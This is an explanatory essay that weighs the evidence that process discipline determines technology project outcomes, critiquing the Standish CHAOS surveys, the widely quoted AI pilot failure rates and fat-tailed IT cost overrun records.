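# How strong is the evidence that process discipline determines technology project outcomes?

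## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Process discipline is the degree to which a team follows defined, repeated and checked procedures, rather than just having them on paper. In technology projects, for example, teams write down what the system must do before anyone builds it. Managers review the work at the end of each stage and fund the next stage only if the work passes. Programmers ship code only after it passes a fixed set of tests. Large organisations often run a project office, a central staff that keeps the plans, collects progress reports and checks that teams use the agreed methods. Agile teams, which deliver software in short cycles instead of following one long plan, have their own routines, such as a brief daily meeting and a working version every week or two.

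Many managers, standards bodies and governments hold that technology projects succeed when teams follow such procedures and fail when they do not.

Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, suggested judging whether an organisation follows its procedures by watching what it does in a crisis. If it abandons them and goes back to coding and testing, it probably never had much of a process. Humphrey, who had worked on software quality at IBM, recommended that managers size the job and plan it before they promise a date, review progress every quarter and control changes to the requirements. He also recommended a separate assurance group, between 5 and 10 per cent of the size of the development staff, to check that people do the work the way they are supposed to and report independently to senior management.

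### Where the belief came from

The usual account begins in October 1968 at Garmisch, Germany, where NATO's Science Committee sponsored a working conference of more than fifty software specialists from eleven countries. The organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to provoke, since it implied that software makers lacked the theory and practical disciplines of established engineers. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the conference report, records a long argument over what some members called the "software crisis". McClure wrote that software seemed never to arrive on time, meet its specification or keep to its estimated cost. Kolence disliked the word "crisis" because, he said, only large systems gave trouble, not sorting programs or payroll systems.

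Speakers at Garmisch named weak procedure as only one of several causes of trouble in software projects. Kinslow compared building IBM's new operating systems to building a record-breaking bridge from untried materials, which no engineer would attempt. McClure asked for a "business-like approach to project control", but he also blamed firms that insisted on a new design every time, gave their staff no chance to gain relevant experience and promised customers more than they could deliver.

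The historian Thomas Haigh thinks later writers have made too much of the 1968 conference. In *Dijkstra's Crisis* (2010), he points out that no manager responsible for ordinary corporate programming attended, and that the phrase "software crisis" spread mainly after a 1972 lecture by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The conference is therefore poor evidence about the typical business project of its day. Large systems did have real problems, though, and Randell (2018) wrote in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that some large custom-built projects still had problems much like those of 1968.

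The belief was formalised to meet the needs of a very large customer, the US military. Humphrey (1992), in *Introduction to Software Process Improvement*, cited an unpublished review of 17 major US defence software contracts. They were scheduled to take 28 months on average and ran 20 months late on average, and none finished on time. In 1986 the Air Force asked the Software Engineering Institute, which the Department of Defense had set up at Carnegie Mellon University, for a consistent way to identify the most capable contractors. The institute produced a questionnaire in 1987 and the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in 1991.

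The CMM gives an organisation a maturity level from 1 to 5, based on how defined and measured its software process is. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes level 1 as improvised, with success depending on the "heroics" of good people. At level 2 an organisation tracks cost and schedule and can repeat earlier successes on similar work. At level 3 every project uses a version of one documented standard process. Level 4 adds detailed measurement, and a level 5 organisation uses the measurements to keep improving. The institute released a broader successor, CMMI, in 2000, and many US government contracts require it.

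The scheme was developed before there was enough evidence to support it. Humphrey's early tests, on about 35 projects in ten organisations, checked whether the levels fairly described real software groups, not whether groups at higher levels delivered better results. As late as 1993, Paulk and colleagues had so few examples of levels 4 and 5 that they defined those levels partly by analogy with other industries.

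The Project Management Institute and similar professional associations publish "bodies of knowledge", standard accounts of what a project manager should do. These drew on academic research into the factors behind successful projects, but that research was less settled than the standards suggest. In *Factors, frameworks and theory*, Irvine and Hall counted 488 separate success factors in 56 papers on information systems projects, with little agreement between the lists.

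In 2001, in reaction, seventeen software developers published the Manifesto for Agile Software Development, which put "individuals and interactions over processes and tools". An agile team that holds its meetings, ships every fortnight and tests every change is still following defined, repeated and checked procedures, even though the manifesto, taken literally, rejects process discipline. Such a team may be more disciplined than one that has manuals but doesn't read them. The two approaches have also moved closer, since the 2010 version of CMMI accommodates agile methods, according to IT Business Edge's *CMMI for Development Excerpt*.

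### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that process discipline matters may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that, of two otherwise identical projects, the more disciplined one has the better chance of success. The strong claim is that discipline determines the outcome, or at least explains most of the difference between projects that go well and projects that go badly.

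Advocates have moved between the two claims. In 1987 Humphrey wrote that once an organisation's work is stable and repeatable, "a consistently better result can only be produced by improving the process", which is close to the strong claim. Five years later Humphrey acknowledged that performance also depends on things no process can control, such as changes in what users need and surprises in the technology. The Software Engineering Institute's *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, assumes only that the quality of a process "highly" influences the quality of the product. McLeod and MacDonell (2011), who surveyed the field in *Factors that Affect Software Systems Development Project Outcomes*, treat the development process as one of four interacting groups of influences, alongside the people involved, the content of the project and the surrounding organisation, and they decline to rank them.

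The weak claim can be true even if discipline explains little of the variation in project outcomes. Suppose that half of all projects are disciplined, that 60 per cent of those succeed against 50 per cent of the rest, and that discipline causes the whole gap. A manager would be sensible to pay for the extra ten points, but discipline would account for only about 1 per cent of the variance (the standard measure of how much results differ). For it to account for half, about 85 per cent of disciplined projects and only about 15 per cent of the others would have to succeed. In the 60-to-50 case, 40 of every 90 failed projects were disciplined, so a failure is only weak evidence that the team cut corners.

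### What counts as success

"Success" also has two meanings here. Baccarini (1999), in *The logical framework method for defining project success*, separates project management success from product success. Project management success means delivery on time, on budget and with the planned scope. Product success means that people use the delivered system and that it brings the benefits it was built for. A project can have the first without the second. In a case that Peppard and colleagues described in 2007, a company's new customer relationship management software arrived on time, on budget and to specification, but brought the company no immediate benefits.

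Much of the evidence is only about project management success. The Standish Group, the consultancy behind the best-known failure rates, counts a project as a success if it is on time, on budget and has the required features, according to an Open University course on IT systems. Planning and change control procedures are designed to meet those targets, so a link between discipline and this kind of success would be unsurprising, and it would not show whether anyone wanted the system.

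A project's overrun, the ratio of its actual cost or time to the estimate, depends on the estimate as well as the work. A system that costs £12 million against an estimate of £10 million has an overrun of 1.2. If the same team had estimated £12 million, the overrun would have been 1.0 and the customer would have paid the same amount. Better estimates are useful, but a lower overrun does not by itself show that the work was cheaper or better.

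### A table that could test the claim

Imagine 200 finished projects, half with a disciplined process and half without. The figures are invented.

| | Succeeded | Failed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the process | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Without it | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| All projects | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Testing the claim requires the four inner cells. A failure rate gives only the bottom row, which shows that 90 of 200 projects, or 45 per cent, failed. That row would be the same if 55 projects in each group had succeeded and the process made no difference, or if the two upper rows were swapped and the process did harm. A higher or lower failure rate would not help, because the rate does not compare teams that followed a process with teams that did not.

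With all four cells filled, the process looks good: 70 per cent success against 40. The gap could still have several causes.

One is a confounder, something that affects both the process a team uses and its results, and so can create or hide a link between them. Familiarity with the work is a likely example. Humphrey remarked in 1987 that organisations at the second of his five levels tend to think they have mastered software, when their strength comes from having done similar work before. Suppose that 80 of the 100 projects with the process were familiar work, compared with 20 of the 100 without it, and that familiar projects succeed 80 per cent of the time and new ones 30 per cent, whatever the process. The projects with the process then produce 64 successes on familiar work and 6 on new work, or 70 in all. The others produce 16 and 24, or 40 in all. These are the figures in the table,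 even though the process had no effect.

Confounders can also make a useful process look useless, for example if managers impose the heaviest procedures on their riskiest projects. Project size is another complication. According to *From Anarchy to Optimizing* (1993), a magazine article on the CMM in Software Development, the skill of one or two programmers largely determines the quality of a small program, while process also matters strongly on larger ones.

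Reverse causation means that the result shapes the supposed cause. Paulk and colleagues observed that immature organisations often cut reviews and testing when a project falls behind schedule. An investigator who later finds a late project with no reviews may conclude that the missing reviews made it late. Suppose 30 of the 60 failures in the second row began with the process and dropped it once they were in trouble. If they are counted as projects with the process, the success rates become 54 per cent with the process and 57 per cent without, and the advantage of the process disappears.

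Selection distorts evidence when the cases observed are not typical of all cases. During the 1980s, writers on the software crisis often cited a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that showed a very high failure rate. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a researcher eventually reread the report and found that the GAO had openly said it studied projects already known to be failing. Selection can just as easily make a process look better than it is. If firms that are proud of their methods report all 70 of their successes but only 10 of their 30 failures, their reported success rate is 88 per cent, when the true rate is 70 per cent.

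Random assignment deals with both confounders and reverse causation. A coin toss before each project starts decides whether the team uses the process. Familiar and unfamiliar jobs, and strong and weak teams, then divide about equally between the two groups, and nothing that happens later can influence the toss. Any remaining gap between the groups comes from the process or from chance. With 100 projects in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so a trial of that size could miss a true ten-point benefit. Detecting one reliably would take nearly 400 projects in each group, more than most companies run in many years. Teams may also not follow the process they were assigned, so researchers have to check what they did.

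The next best evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which an event outside the teams' control sorts projects almost at random. For example, a government might require stage reviews for every project above £10 million. Projects budgeted at £9.8 million and £10.2 million are probably much alike apart from the reviews, so comparing the two groups is informative unless managers trim or split their budgets to stay under the threshold.

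The existing evidence falls well short of this ideal. Surveys of failure rates give only the bottom row of the table. Cost records give the size of each project's overrun instead of a yes or no, and they show whether overruns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate averages. Questionnaires fill all four cells by asking managers about their methods and their results. They are open to common-method bias, a correlation that arises because the same person reports both the cause and the effect in the same questionnaire. Company records compare results before and after an organisation improved its process, often as it climbed the maturity levels. Trials and imposed rules come closest to the coin toss. Inquiries into single failures describe one project from the "failed" column in great detail, usually with no other project for comparison.

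The same questions apply to AI safety processes, the procedures developers follow to find or limit harm, such as testing before release, written risk thresholds, outside review and incident reporting. A table of AI systems could have the same rows, with harm in place of failure, but it would also need each system's capability and exposure. Capability is what the system can do, measured for example by the length of task it can complete. Exposure is the amount of use over which people count incidents, such as sessions or hours of work. The table would need it because a system that hardly anyone uses will have few incidents under any process.

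## How many technology projects fail, and who says so

People quote failure rates when they argue for better project methods, but these rates alone cannot show whether process discipline determines outcomes. Estimates of the share of technology projects that succeed range from 7 to 90 per cent, and much of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as success.

### The CHAOS surveys

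The best-known failure rates go back to the Standish Group's 1994 *CHAOS* report. The consultancy surveyed 365 IT executives, whose answers covered 8,380 applications, or about 23 each. Few of the companies were small in the ordinary sense, since Standish's "small" category meant annual revenue of $100 million to $200 million.

Standish classed 16.2 per cent of projects as successful, meaning that they finished on time and on budget with every feature originally specified. Another 52.7 per cent were "challenged", meaning that they produced a working system, but late, over budget and with fewer features. The remaining 31.1 per cent were "impaired", meaning that the company cancelled them. Large companies had the lowest success rate, 9 per cent, against 28 per cent for small ones. Standish estimated that American companies and government agencies would spend $81 billion in 1995 on software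 projects that they would cancel.

The consultancy also asked the executives why projects succeed. They most often named user involvement, support from senior management and clear requirements, and "proper planning" came fourth with 9.6 per cent of the answers. Standish did not record which of the 8,380 applications had proper planning, so these answers are opinions about causes. It then turned the list into a 100-point score and applied it to four projects. A cancelled driving-licence system in California scored 10, and a hotel booking system that Hyatt had finished early and under budget scored 100. Standish already knew how all four projects had ended, and it is easy to say that a project's planning was poor when you know that it collapsed.

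Standish repeated the survey many times. In 2024, Loureiro, Gomes and colleagues gathered published results up to 2018 in *Information systems project success surveys*, and Varajão and Trigo gave the 2020 figures in *Assessing IT Project Success*.

| Standish report | Successful (%) | Challenged (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | 53 | 31 |
| 2001 | 28 | 49 | 23 |
| 2007 | 35 | 46 | 19 |
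| 2013 | 39 | 43 | 18 |
| 2015 | 36 | 45 | 19 |
| 2018 | 36 | 45 | 19 |
| 2020 | 31 | 50 | 19 |

Standish changed its definitions over the years, which makes it harder to tell whether the industry improved quickly until about 2007 and then stopped, as these figures suggest. In 1994 Standish counted only cancelled projects as failures, but by 2013 it also counted finished systems that nobody ever used. In 2015 it added a "modern" definition, under which a project could depart from its original scope and still succeed if the customer was satisfied. By 2018 it had also added "pure success", which combined customer satisfaction with the value returned to the organisation. The 2015 and 2018 rows use the traditional definition, and the 2020 row may not be comparable with them.

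### The 189 per cent overrun

The 1994 survey also produced a famous figure of 189 per cent for cost overruns. Jørgensen and Moløkken, two Norwegian researchers who had used the figure uncritically in their own work, checked it in 2006. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, they could not find a definition of the measure in Standish's publications, only three contradictory descriptions. In one, Standish wrote that 52.7 per cent of projects would overrun their estimates by 189 per cent. In another, 189 per cent was the average for challenged and cancelled projects together. In the third, 52.7 per cent of projects would cost 189 per cent *of* their estimates, which is an overrun of only 89 per cent.

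Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average overrun from the bands in which Standish had reported its results and got close to 89 per cent, which means that projects cost about 1.89 times their estimates. The wording of the 1994 report supports them. Standish wrote that almost a third of the projects had cost overruns of "150 to 200%", but in its own table only 10.2 per cent exceeded their estimates by 101 to 200 per cent. Another 29.6 per cent exceeded them by 51 to 100 per cent, and so cost 151 to 200 per cent of the estimate. The "almost a third" fits only if Standish was quoting total cost and calling it overrun. For the average overrun to be 189 per cent, the 4.4 per cent of projects in the top band would have had to exceed their estimates by about 2,500 per cent on average.

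Even a ratio of 1.89 is far above what other researchers found at the time. Jørgensen and Moløkken compared it with three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984, 1988 and 1992, two in the United States and one in Canada. In all three, the average cost was 33 or 34 per cent above the estimate. Unlike Standish's average, those surveys included successful projects, but this explains little of the difference. If the 16 per cent of projects that succeeded came in exactly on budget, including them would lower Standish's average overrun from 89 per cent to about 75.

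People who quoted the number also disagreed about what it meant. In a sample of 50 web pages, Jørgensen and Moløkken found that half gave it as an overrun of 189 per cent and the other half as a cost of 189 per cent of the estimate or, equivalently, an overrun of 89 per cent. Only 6 per cent stated that it covered challenged projects alone. The inflated figure also made weak results look good. One report described a project that had cost about two and a half times its estimate as not that bad, on the grounds that it beat the industry average.

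When the two researchers asked Standish how it had chosen the projects, the company replied that giving out such information would be like giving away its business for free. They found a partial answer in a 2003 edition of the CHAOS report, where Standish wrote that in 1994 it had contacted a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". Executives asked for failure stories will tend to describe their worst projects, so the sample would have much the same fault as the GAO report of the 1980s, which covered only projects already in trouble.

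Standish's later figures fit this explanation. Its average cost overrun fell from 189 per cent in 1994 to 142 per cent in 1996, 69 per cent in 1998 and 43 per cent in 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubted that an industry could halve its overruns in two years, and thought Standish might have moved gradually to a more typical sample. If so, part of the rise in the success rate between 1994 and 2001 also came from a change in whom Standish surveyed. They did not claim to have proved bias, which would require data Standish will not release.

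### How estimating habits change the success rate

Even with clear definitions and a random sample, Standish's success rate would still depend on how companies estimate. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, showed this in 2010 in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*. They applied Standish's definitions to records of 1,211 real projects, with 5,457 forecasts made at various stages.

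Standish's definition counts underestimates of cost against a project, but not overestimates. A project that costs 5 per cent more than its first estimate misses the target, while one that costs a third of its first estimate meets it, even though the second estimate was far less accurate and the company may have tied up money that it could have spent elsewhere.

One multinational company in the data had adopted Standish's definitions to judge its own projects. Its managers responded by overstating their budget requests, which gave them a safety margin. By Standish's measure, 67 per cent of its projects succeeded, but its forecasts were the worst in the data.

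Landmark Graphics, which makes software for the oil industry, erred in the opposite direction. Its first estimates were almost always too low, and only 7 of its 121 projects, or 5.8 per cent, finished within them. Eveleens and Verhoef then reversed the direction of every error. A project that was expected to last 10 months and lasted 15, for example, becomes one that was expected to last 15 months and lasted 10. Both estimates are wrong by a factor of 1.5. The reversal turns the 114 late projects into early ones and the 7 successes into overruns, so the success rate rises from 5.8 to 94.2 per cent, although the forecasts are exactly as inaccurate as before.

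The same thing happens in an invented example. Suppose a company gives five projects the same estimate, and they then cost £8 million, £9 million, £10 million, £11 million and £12 million.

| Estimate for each project | Projects within the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| £7.5 million | 0 of 5 | £2.5 million |
| £10 million | 3 of 5 | £1.2 million |
| £20 million | 5 of 5 | £10 million |

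The £10 million estimate is the most useful for planning, but the £20 million estimate wins on Standish's measure.

A company that estimates well can therefore score poorly. If its estimates are too low as often as they are too high, it will keep to its budget about half the time. If it also has an even chance of meeting its deadline and of delivering every feature, and the three results are independent, only one project in eight, or 12.5 per cent, will count as successful. If the three results always go together, half will. All of Standish's published success rates, from 16 to 39 per cent, lie between those two figures, so they are compatible with estimates that are right on average. Estimates probably do run low, though, given the average overrun of about a third in the surveys that Jørgensen and Moløkken trusted. *What project cost records show* covers how unevenly overruns are spread,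 which an average hides.

Estimating habits have less influence on the share of projects cancelled, which has stayed near 19 per cent in Standish's reports since 2007. But a company with strict stage reviews should cancel more projects than one without them, because reviews are meant to stop work that no longer makes sense. Standish would record the extra cancellations as failures.

A company that tightens its process discipline often also changes how it sets budgets, for example by requiring a contingency reserve or letting managers revise the estimate after they have studied the requirements. Its success rate could then rise even if its teams build software exactly as they did before. Eveleens and Verhoef also objected that the industry-wide average has no clear meaning, because it mixes unknown proportions of companies that inflate their estimates and companies that understate them.

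Jim Johnson, Standish's chairman, replied that everything in the CHAOS reports should be "considered Standish opinion" and that readers use it at their own risk. He did not address the effect of padded estimates. The later definitions meet part of the criticism, because "satisfactory result" no longer requires a project to deliver its original list of features, but they still compare time and cost with an estimate.

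### What other surveys found

Other surveys besides Standish's report low success rates, but nearly all of them judge projects the way Standish does. Loureiro and colleagues narrowed 24,390 results from academic databases to 28 surveys from three decades that reported comparable success figures. Eleven used Standish's classes, and all eleven found success rates below 50 per cent. Fourteen used other criteria or did not state them clearly. Their success rates range from 7 to 72 per cent, with nine above 50. The last three gave separate results for cost, time and scope instead of an overall rate. Every survey with a success rate under 30 per cent either used only time, cost and scope or did not specify its criteria.

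Two studies led by the same researcher show how much the reported success rate depends on the classes used. Sauer and Cuthbertson applied Standish's classes to British projects in 2003 and found 16 per cent successful and 75 per cent challenged. In 2007 Sauer and two other colleagues sorted 412 projects into five types, from abandoned to "star performers". They classed 249 projects as good performers and 30 as stars, which Loureiro and colleagues count as a 68 per cent success rate. That is about four times the 2003 rate, and project management is unlikely to have improved that much in four years.

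The lowest success rate in the review, 6.9 per cent, comes from a 2020 survey in developing countries, in which 60 per cent of respondents gave no answer about success. Among those who answered, the rate was about 17 per cent. Rates also differ because researchers choose different minimum scores for success. For a 2022 survey with a scale from 0 to 10, the review counted only scores of 9 and 10 as success, which gave a rate of 28 per cent. A cut-off at 7 or 8 would have given a higher rate.

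The review also has limits. Loureiro and colleagues had to convert many results into Standish's classes by hand, and some studies they found did not describe their samples or the type of project. João Varajão, one of the reviewers, also co-wrote six of the 28 surveys.

The most optimistic survey is also by Varajão, who with Trigo asked 193 IT project managers to rate the overall success of one project from 1, total failure, to 7, total success. About 90 per cent gave a rating above the midpoint, and 62 per cent chose 6 or 7. They concluded that IT projects are achieving high levels of success, and remarked that the digital age could not exist otherwise.

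Their survey covers product success more fully than Standish's early reports did. They asked managers about projects that had ended at least six months earlier, so the managers could know what had happened afterwards. In 82 per cent of cases the client was using the system, and in 86 per cent the client had since bought maintenance or a new project from the same supplier. The managers' overall ratings correlated more strongly with benefits to the client (0.75) than with cost (0.36). Apparently a project can go over budget and still satisfy its manager and probably its client.

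The survey, though, overstates how often projects succeed, the opposite error to Standish's "failure stories". The managers worked for suppliers and were rating their own work. The researchers recruited them by writing to IT companies, approaching people on LinkedIn and asking respondents to suggest others, and promised a kilogram of rice to charity for each completed questionnaire. Managers whose projects had failed badly had less reason to reply.

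The question also covered only the last completed project, so it excluded cancelled ones. If about one project in five were cancelled, as in Standish's figures, 90 per cent of completed projects would be only about 73 per cent of all projects. Repeat purchases are not proof of success either, because a client may need maintenance for a system it dislikes. Varajão and Trigo checked whether managers had reported on unusually successful projects by asking how their other projects for the same client had gone. Most said about as well, but both answers came from the same manager.

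The 2024 article also almost certainly reuses a survey from 2019 or earlier. Loureiro and colleagues list a 2019 conference paper by Varajão, Trigo and another colleague on software projects in Portugal, which has the same number of respondents, 193, and the same 62 per cent in the top two grades.

### Failure rates for AI projects

Claimed failure rates for AI projects are usually higher than Standish's. News articles and consultants commonly state that 80, 85 or 95 per cent of AI projects fail, but each of these figures meant something different in its original source.

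The claim that 80 per cent of AI projects fail is usually attributed to RAND, the American research institute. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), researchers interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects go wrong, but did not count projects. The figure comes from a remark in the report that "by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail", twice the rate for other corporate IT projects. The trade article *AI Apocalypse* reproduces this remark. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly traced the figure to research that RAND cites, but many other accounts present it as RAND's finding. The business website MyBusinessFuture has since printed it as 80.3 per cent and credited it to a 2025 RAND publication.

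Similar numbers appeared in the press well before RAND's interviews. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, a Fortune newsletter about the head of an AI software company, mentioned surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83 and 92 per cent. The newsletter was about projects that do not bring the expected financial returns, a much broader definition of failure than cancellation.

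The comparison with other IT projects is also doubtful. If 80 per cent is twice the ordinary rate, the ordinary rate must be 40 per cent. Standish's 2020 figures put it at 19 per cent, or 69 per cent if challenged projects count as failures. The AI rate is about four times the first figure but close to the second, so the ratio means little unless both rates use the same definition of failure.

*Avoiding AI failure*, a Packt book chapter, suggests the widespread claim that 85 per cent of AI projects "fail to deliver" grew out of a misreading of a 2018 press release from Gartner, a technology research firm. Gartner had predicted that through 2022 some 85 per cent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. An AI system can produce some erroneous outcomes and still be useful.

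### The 95 per cent figure

In August 2025, Estrada wrote in Fortune that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing (*MIT report*, 2025). Generative AI produces text, images or code, and a pilot is a small trial before full use. Technology shares fell that week, and Kahn described the MIT report as part of the supposed reason (*An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, 2025).

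The source was *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI initiatives. Kahn and other press accounts gave larger numbers, 150 interviews and 350 employees.

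The 95 per cent comes from a chart about AI tools built for a particular task, as opposed to general chatbots. Of the organisations in the study, 60 per cent had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had "successfully implemented" one. The headline figure counts the 80 per cent that had never run a pilot as failures, an error that Wiblin (2026) set out in a podcast episode. Of the organisations that had run a pilot, a quarter succeeded.

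The same subtraction gives an odd result for general chatbots. In that part of the chart, 50 per cent of organisations had piloted a tool and 40 per cent had implemented one, so four in five pilots led to use. The method that produced the 95 per cent figure would still give chatbots a failure rate of 60 per cent.

Challapally and colleagues share the blame with journalists, because they described the result in several incompatible ways. They wrote that 95 per cent of *organisations* were getting zero return, that 5 per cent of integrated *pilots* were extracting millions in value and that 5 per cent of custom *tools* reached production. They also referred to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Elsewhere they estimated that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time and internal projects about 33 per cent. Neither estimate fits with 95 per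 cent of pilots failing.

Their definition of success also changes. Under the chart, a tool succeeds if users or executives credit it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and they measured returns six months after the pilot. A project that broke even after six months, or was on course to pay off in its second year, could fail the stricter test. They acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems and that organisations defined success differently.

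The sample is also small. The chart's figures come from individual interviews, according to the note beside it. If that means the 52 organisations, 5 per cent is two or three of them, and with three successes the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 per cent. Wiblin's corrected rate of a quarter is no more certain, since it would rest on about three successes among ten organisations that had run pilots. His rate shows that the headline misread the chart, but it is a poor estimate of how often AI pilots succeed.

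The authors also had an interest in the conclusion. They argued that current tools fail because they do not learn or remember, and named NANDA among the frameworks that would help. Kahn noted this incentive but saw no sign that the team had skewed its results. Wiblin was harsher, pointing out that all four authors were working on AI agent technology and that the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest.

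A year later, in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*, published in September 2026, Zava (2026) tried to reconstruct the 95 per cent figure and could not. Zava also distinguished the finding that 5 per cent of custom tools reached production from the broader claim about returns. In November, *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026) repeated the broader claim as an established result.

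### More recent AI surveys

Other surveys use different definitions of failure. Kahn cited a 2023 figure from the consultancy Capgemini that 88 per cent of AI pilots never reached production, and a 2025 figure from S&P Global that companies abandoned 42 per cent of generative AI pilots. A pilot can stay out of production without anyone formally abandoning it, so the figures do not necessarily conflict. An abandoned pilot is not always a failure, because companies run pilots to find out cheaply which ideas are worth pursuing.

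Some headlines count firms instead of projects. In *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, Hale (November 2026) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. A firm with many projects is likely to have abandoned at least one. If every firm ran ten projects and each project had a 7 per cent chance of being abandoned, about 52 per cent of firms would have abandoned at least one.

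Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations at the end of 2025. Of these managers, 57 per cent reported at least one failed AI project, but only 20 per cent of AI uses failed outright. Another 28 per cent of uses fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, and the remaining 52 per cent fell in between.

These shares are very close to Standish's 2020 figures for IT projects in general, which were 31 per cent successful, 50 per cent challenged and 19 per cent failed. The match may be a coincidence, since Gartner asked about returns, Standish asked mainly whether projects went to plan, and the managers Gartner surveyed were judging projects in their own departments. Still, the match doesn't support the claim that AI projects fail twice as often as others.

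Gartner also drew lessons about method from the survey, and stressed that success was associated with support from senior management. As evidence, it published the finding that 26 per cent of successful managers said they had full executive support. Without the matching figure for unsuccessful managers, readers cannot tell from this whether support made any difference.

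## What project cost records show

Unlike surveys, cost records don't depend on people remembering how a project went or deciding whether to call it a success. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 in 66 countries. The researchers could calculate the overrun for the 4,677 projects that had both an estimated and an actual cost.

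### Where the records came from

The researchers asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed. They accepted records only from firms that formally tracked both estimates and results. Some of the 29 were software suppliers or consultancies with many clients, so this half of the sample covers 2,739 projects at 872 firms. The other 2,653 projects belonged to 104 US government agencies. Federal agencies have to report their estimated IT costs, and later their actual costs, to the White House budget office. The researchers obtained these reports through freedom of information requests.

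Each estimate came from the final business case and usually included a reserve of no more than 15 per cent. The actual cost excludes maintenance and operation. The records are therefore evidence about project management success, but they cannot show whether anyone used the finished systems.

On average, the projects cost 80 per cent more than their estimates, but the median project was on budget. Only 1,870 of the 4,677 projects, or 40 per cent, went over budget.

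The original article also stated that 26.5 per cent of observations had a ratio above 2, which readers could easily take as a share of all IT projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explained in *Author's clarification* that the percentage covers only the 1,870 projects that went over budget, 495 of which had a ratio above 2. Those 495 are 10.6 per cent of all 4,677 projects.

### A tail that follows a power law

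Many quantities cluster around a typical value. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the example of men's heights, where even the rarest extremes are only about a factor of two from the average. Other quantities, such as the populations of cities, have fat tails, and some of these follow a power law.

Flyvbjerg's team found that a power law fits cost overruns above a ratio of 2, with the density of projects at ratio x proportional to x to the power of −2.3. Integrating this density shows that, among projects above 2, the share with a ratio above x is (x/2) to the power of −1.3. About 41 per cent of the projects above any given ratio in this range therefore also exceed twice that ratio.

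The table applies this formula to the 495 projects. The counts come from the fitted curve, not from the raw records.

| Actual cost divided by estimate | Projects | Share of projects (%) | Share of the sum of all ratios (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 294 | 59 | 19 |
| 4 to 8 | 119 | 24 | 15 |
| 8 to 16 | 49 | 10 | 12 |
| 16 to 32 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Above 32 | 13 | 3 | 44 |

Thirteen projects supply almost half of the total, so any average depends heavily on whether a sample happens to include a few like them.

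The tail still has a finite average. Each band in the table has 41 per cent as many projects as the one before, with ratios twice as high, so it adds 81 per cent as much to the sum, and contributions that keep shrinking at that rate have a finite total. The average is 2 × 1.3 / 0.3, or about 8.7. If the 495 projects average 8.7, the other 4,182 must average about 1.0 to give the overall figure of 1.8, so on this fit about one project in ten accounts for the whole average overrun.

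The variance depends on squared ratios, which quadruple each time the ratio doubles. Because 41 per cent of the projects remain at each doubling, each band adds about 1.6 times as much as the last. The total grows without limit, so the variance is undefined. Any real list of projects has a finite variance, but it will not settle on a fixed value as the list gets longer.

### What this does to a comparison of two processes

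To find out whether a disciplined process saves money, a manager would naturally compare the average overrun of projects that used it with that of projects that did not. When the variance is finite, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of projects, so halving the error takes four times as many projects.

Halving the error of an average takes far more data when the distribution has a fat tail. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) gives the rule that, for distributions with infinite variance, the error of a sum of n values grows as n to the power of 1/α. Here α is 1.3, the exponent for the share of projects above a given ratio. Dividing the sum by n gives the average, so the error of the average shrinks as n to the power of 1/1.3 − 1, or −0.23. Halving that error therefore takes about 20 times as many projects (2 to the power of 4.33).

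Doubling the precision of a comparison with 100 projects in each group would take about 2,000 in each, and doubling it again would take about 40,000, more than eight times the number of projects in Flyvbjerg's analysis. The factor of 20 is uncertain because it depends on the curve's exponent, which averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20 when the researchers refitted the curve to thousands of resampled versions of their data. An exponent of 2.55 would make the factor about 7, and one of 2.15 would make it about 200.

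If a company ran two groups of 100 projects under the same process, the fitted curve implies that each group would have about a one in seven chance of including a project that cost more than 50 times its estimate. One such project would raise its group's average overrun by about 50 percentage points, enough to make the other group's procedures look much more effective.

Published averages also vary. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average ratio of 1.27 for 1,471 projects, against 1.8 in the 2022 article. One in six projects in the 2011 sample was a "Black Swan", and these exceeded their budgets by 200 per cent on average. A later book by Flyvbjerg and Gardner, reviewed in strategy+business's *Why do large projects go over budget?*, states that 18 per cent of IT projects run more than 50 per cent over budget, and that the average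 overrun among these is 447 per cent. The share of projects with very large overruns is almost the same in both accounts, but their average overrun is more than twice as large in the book.

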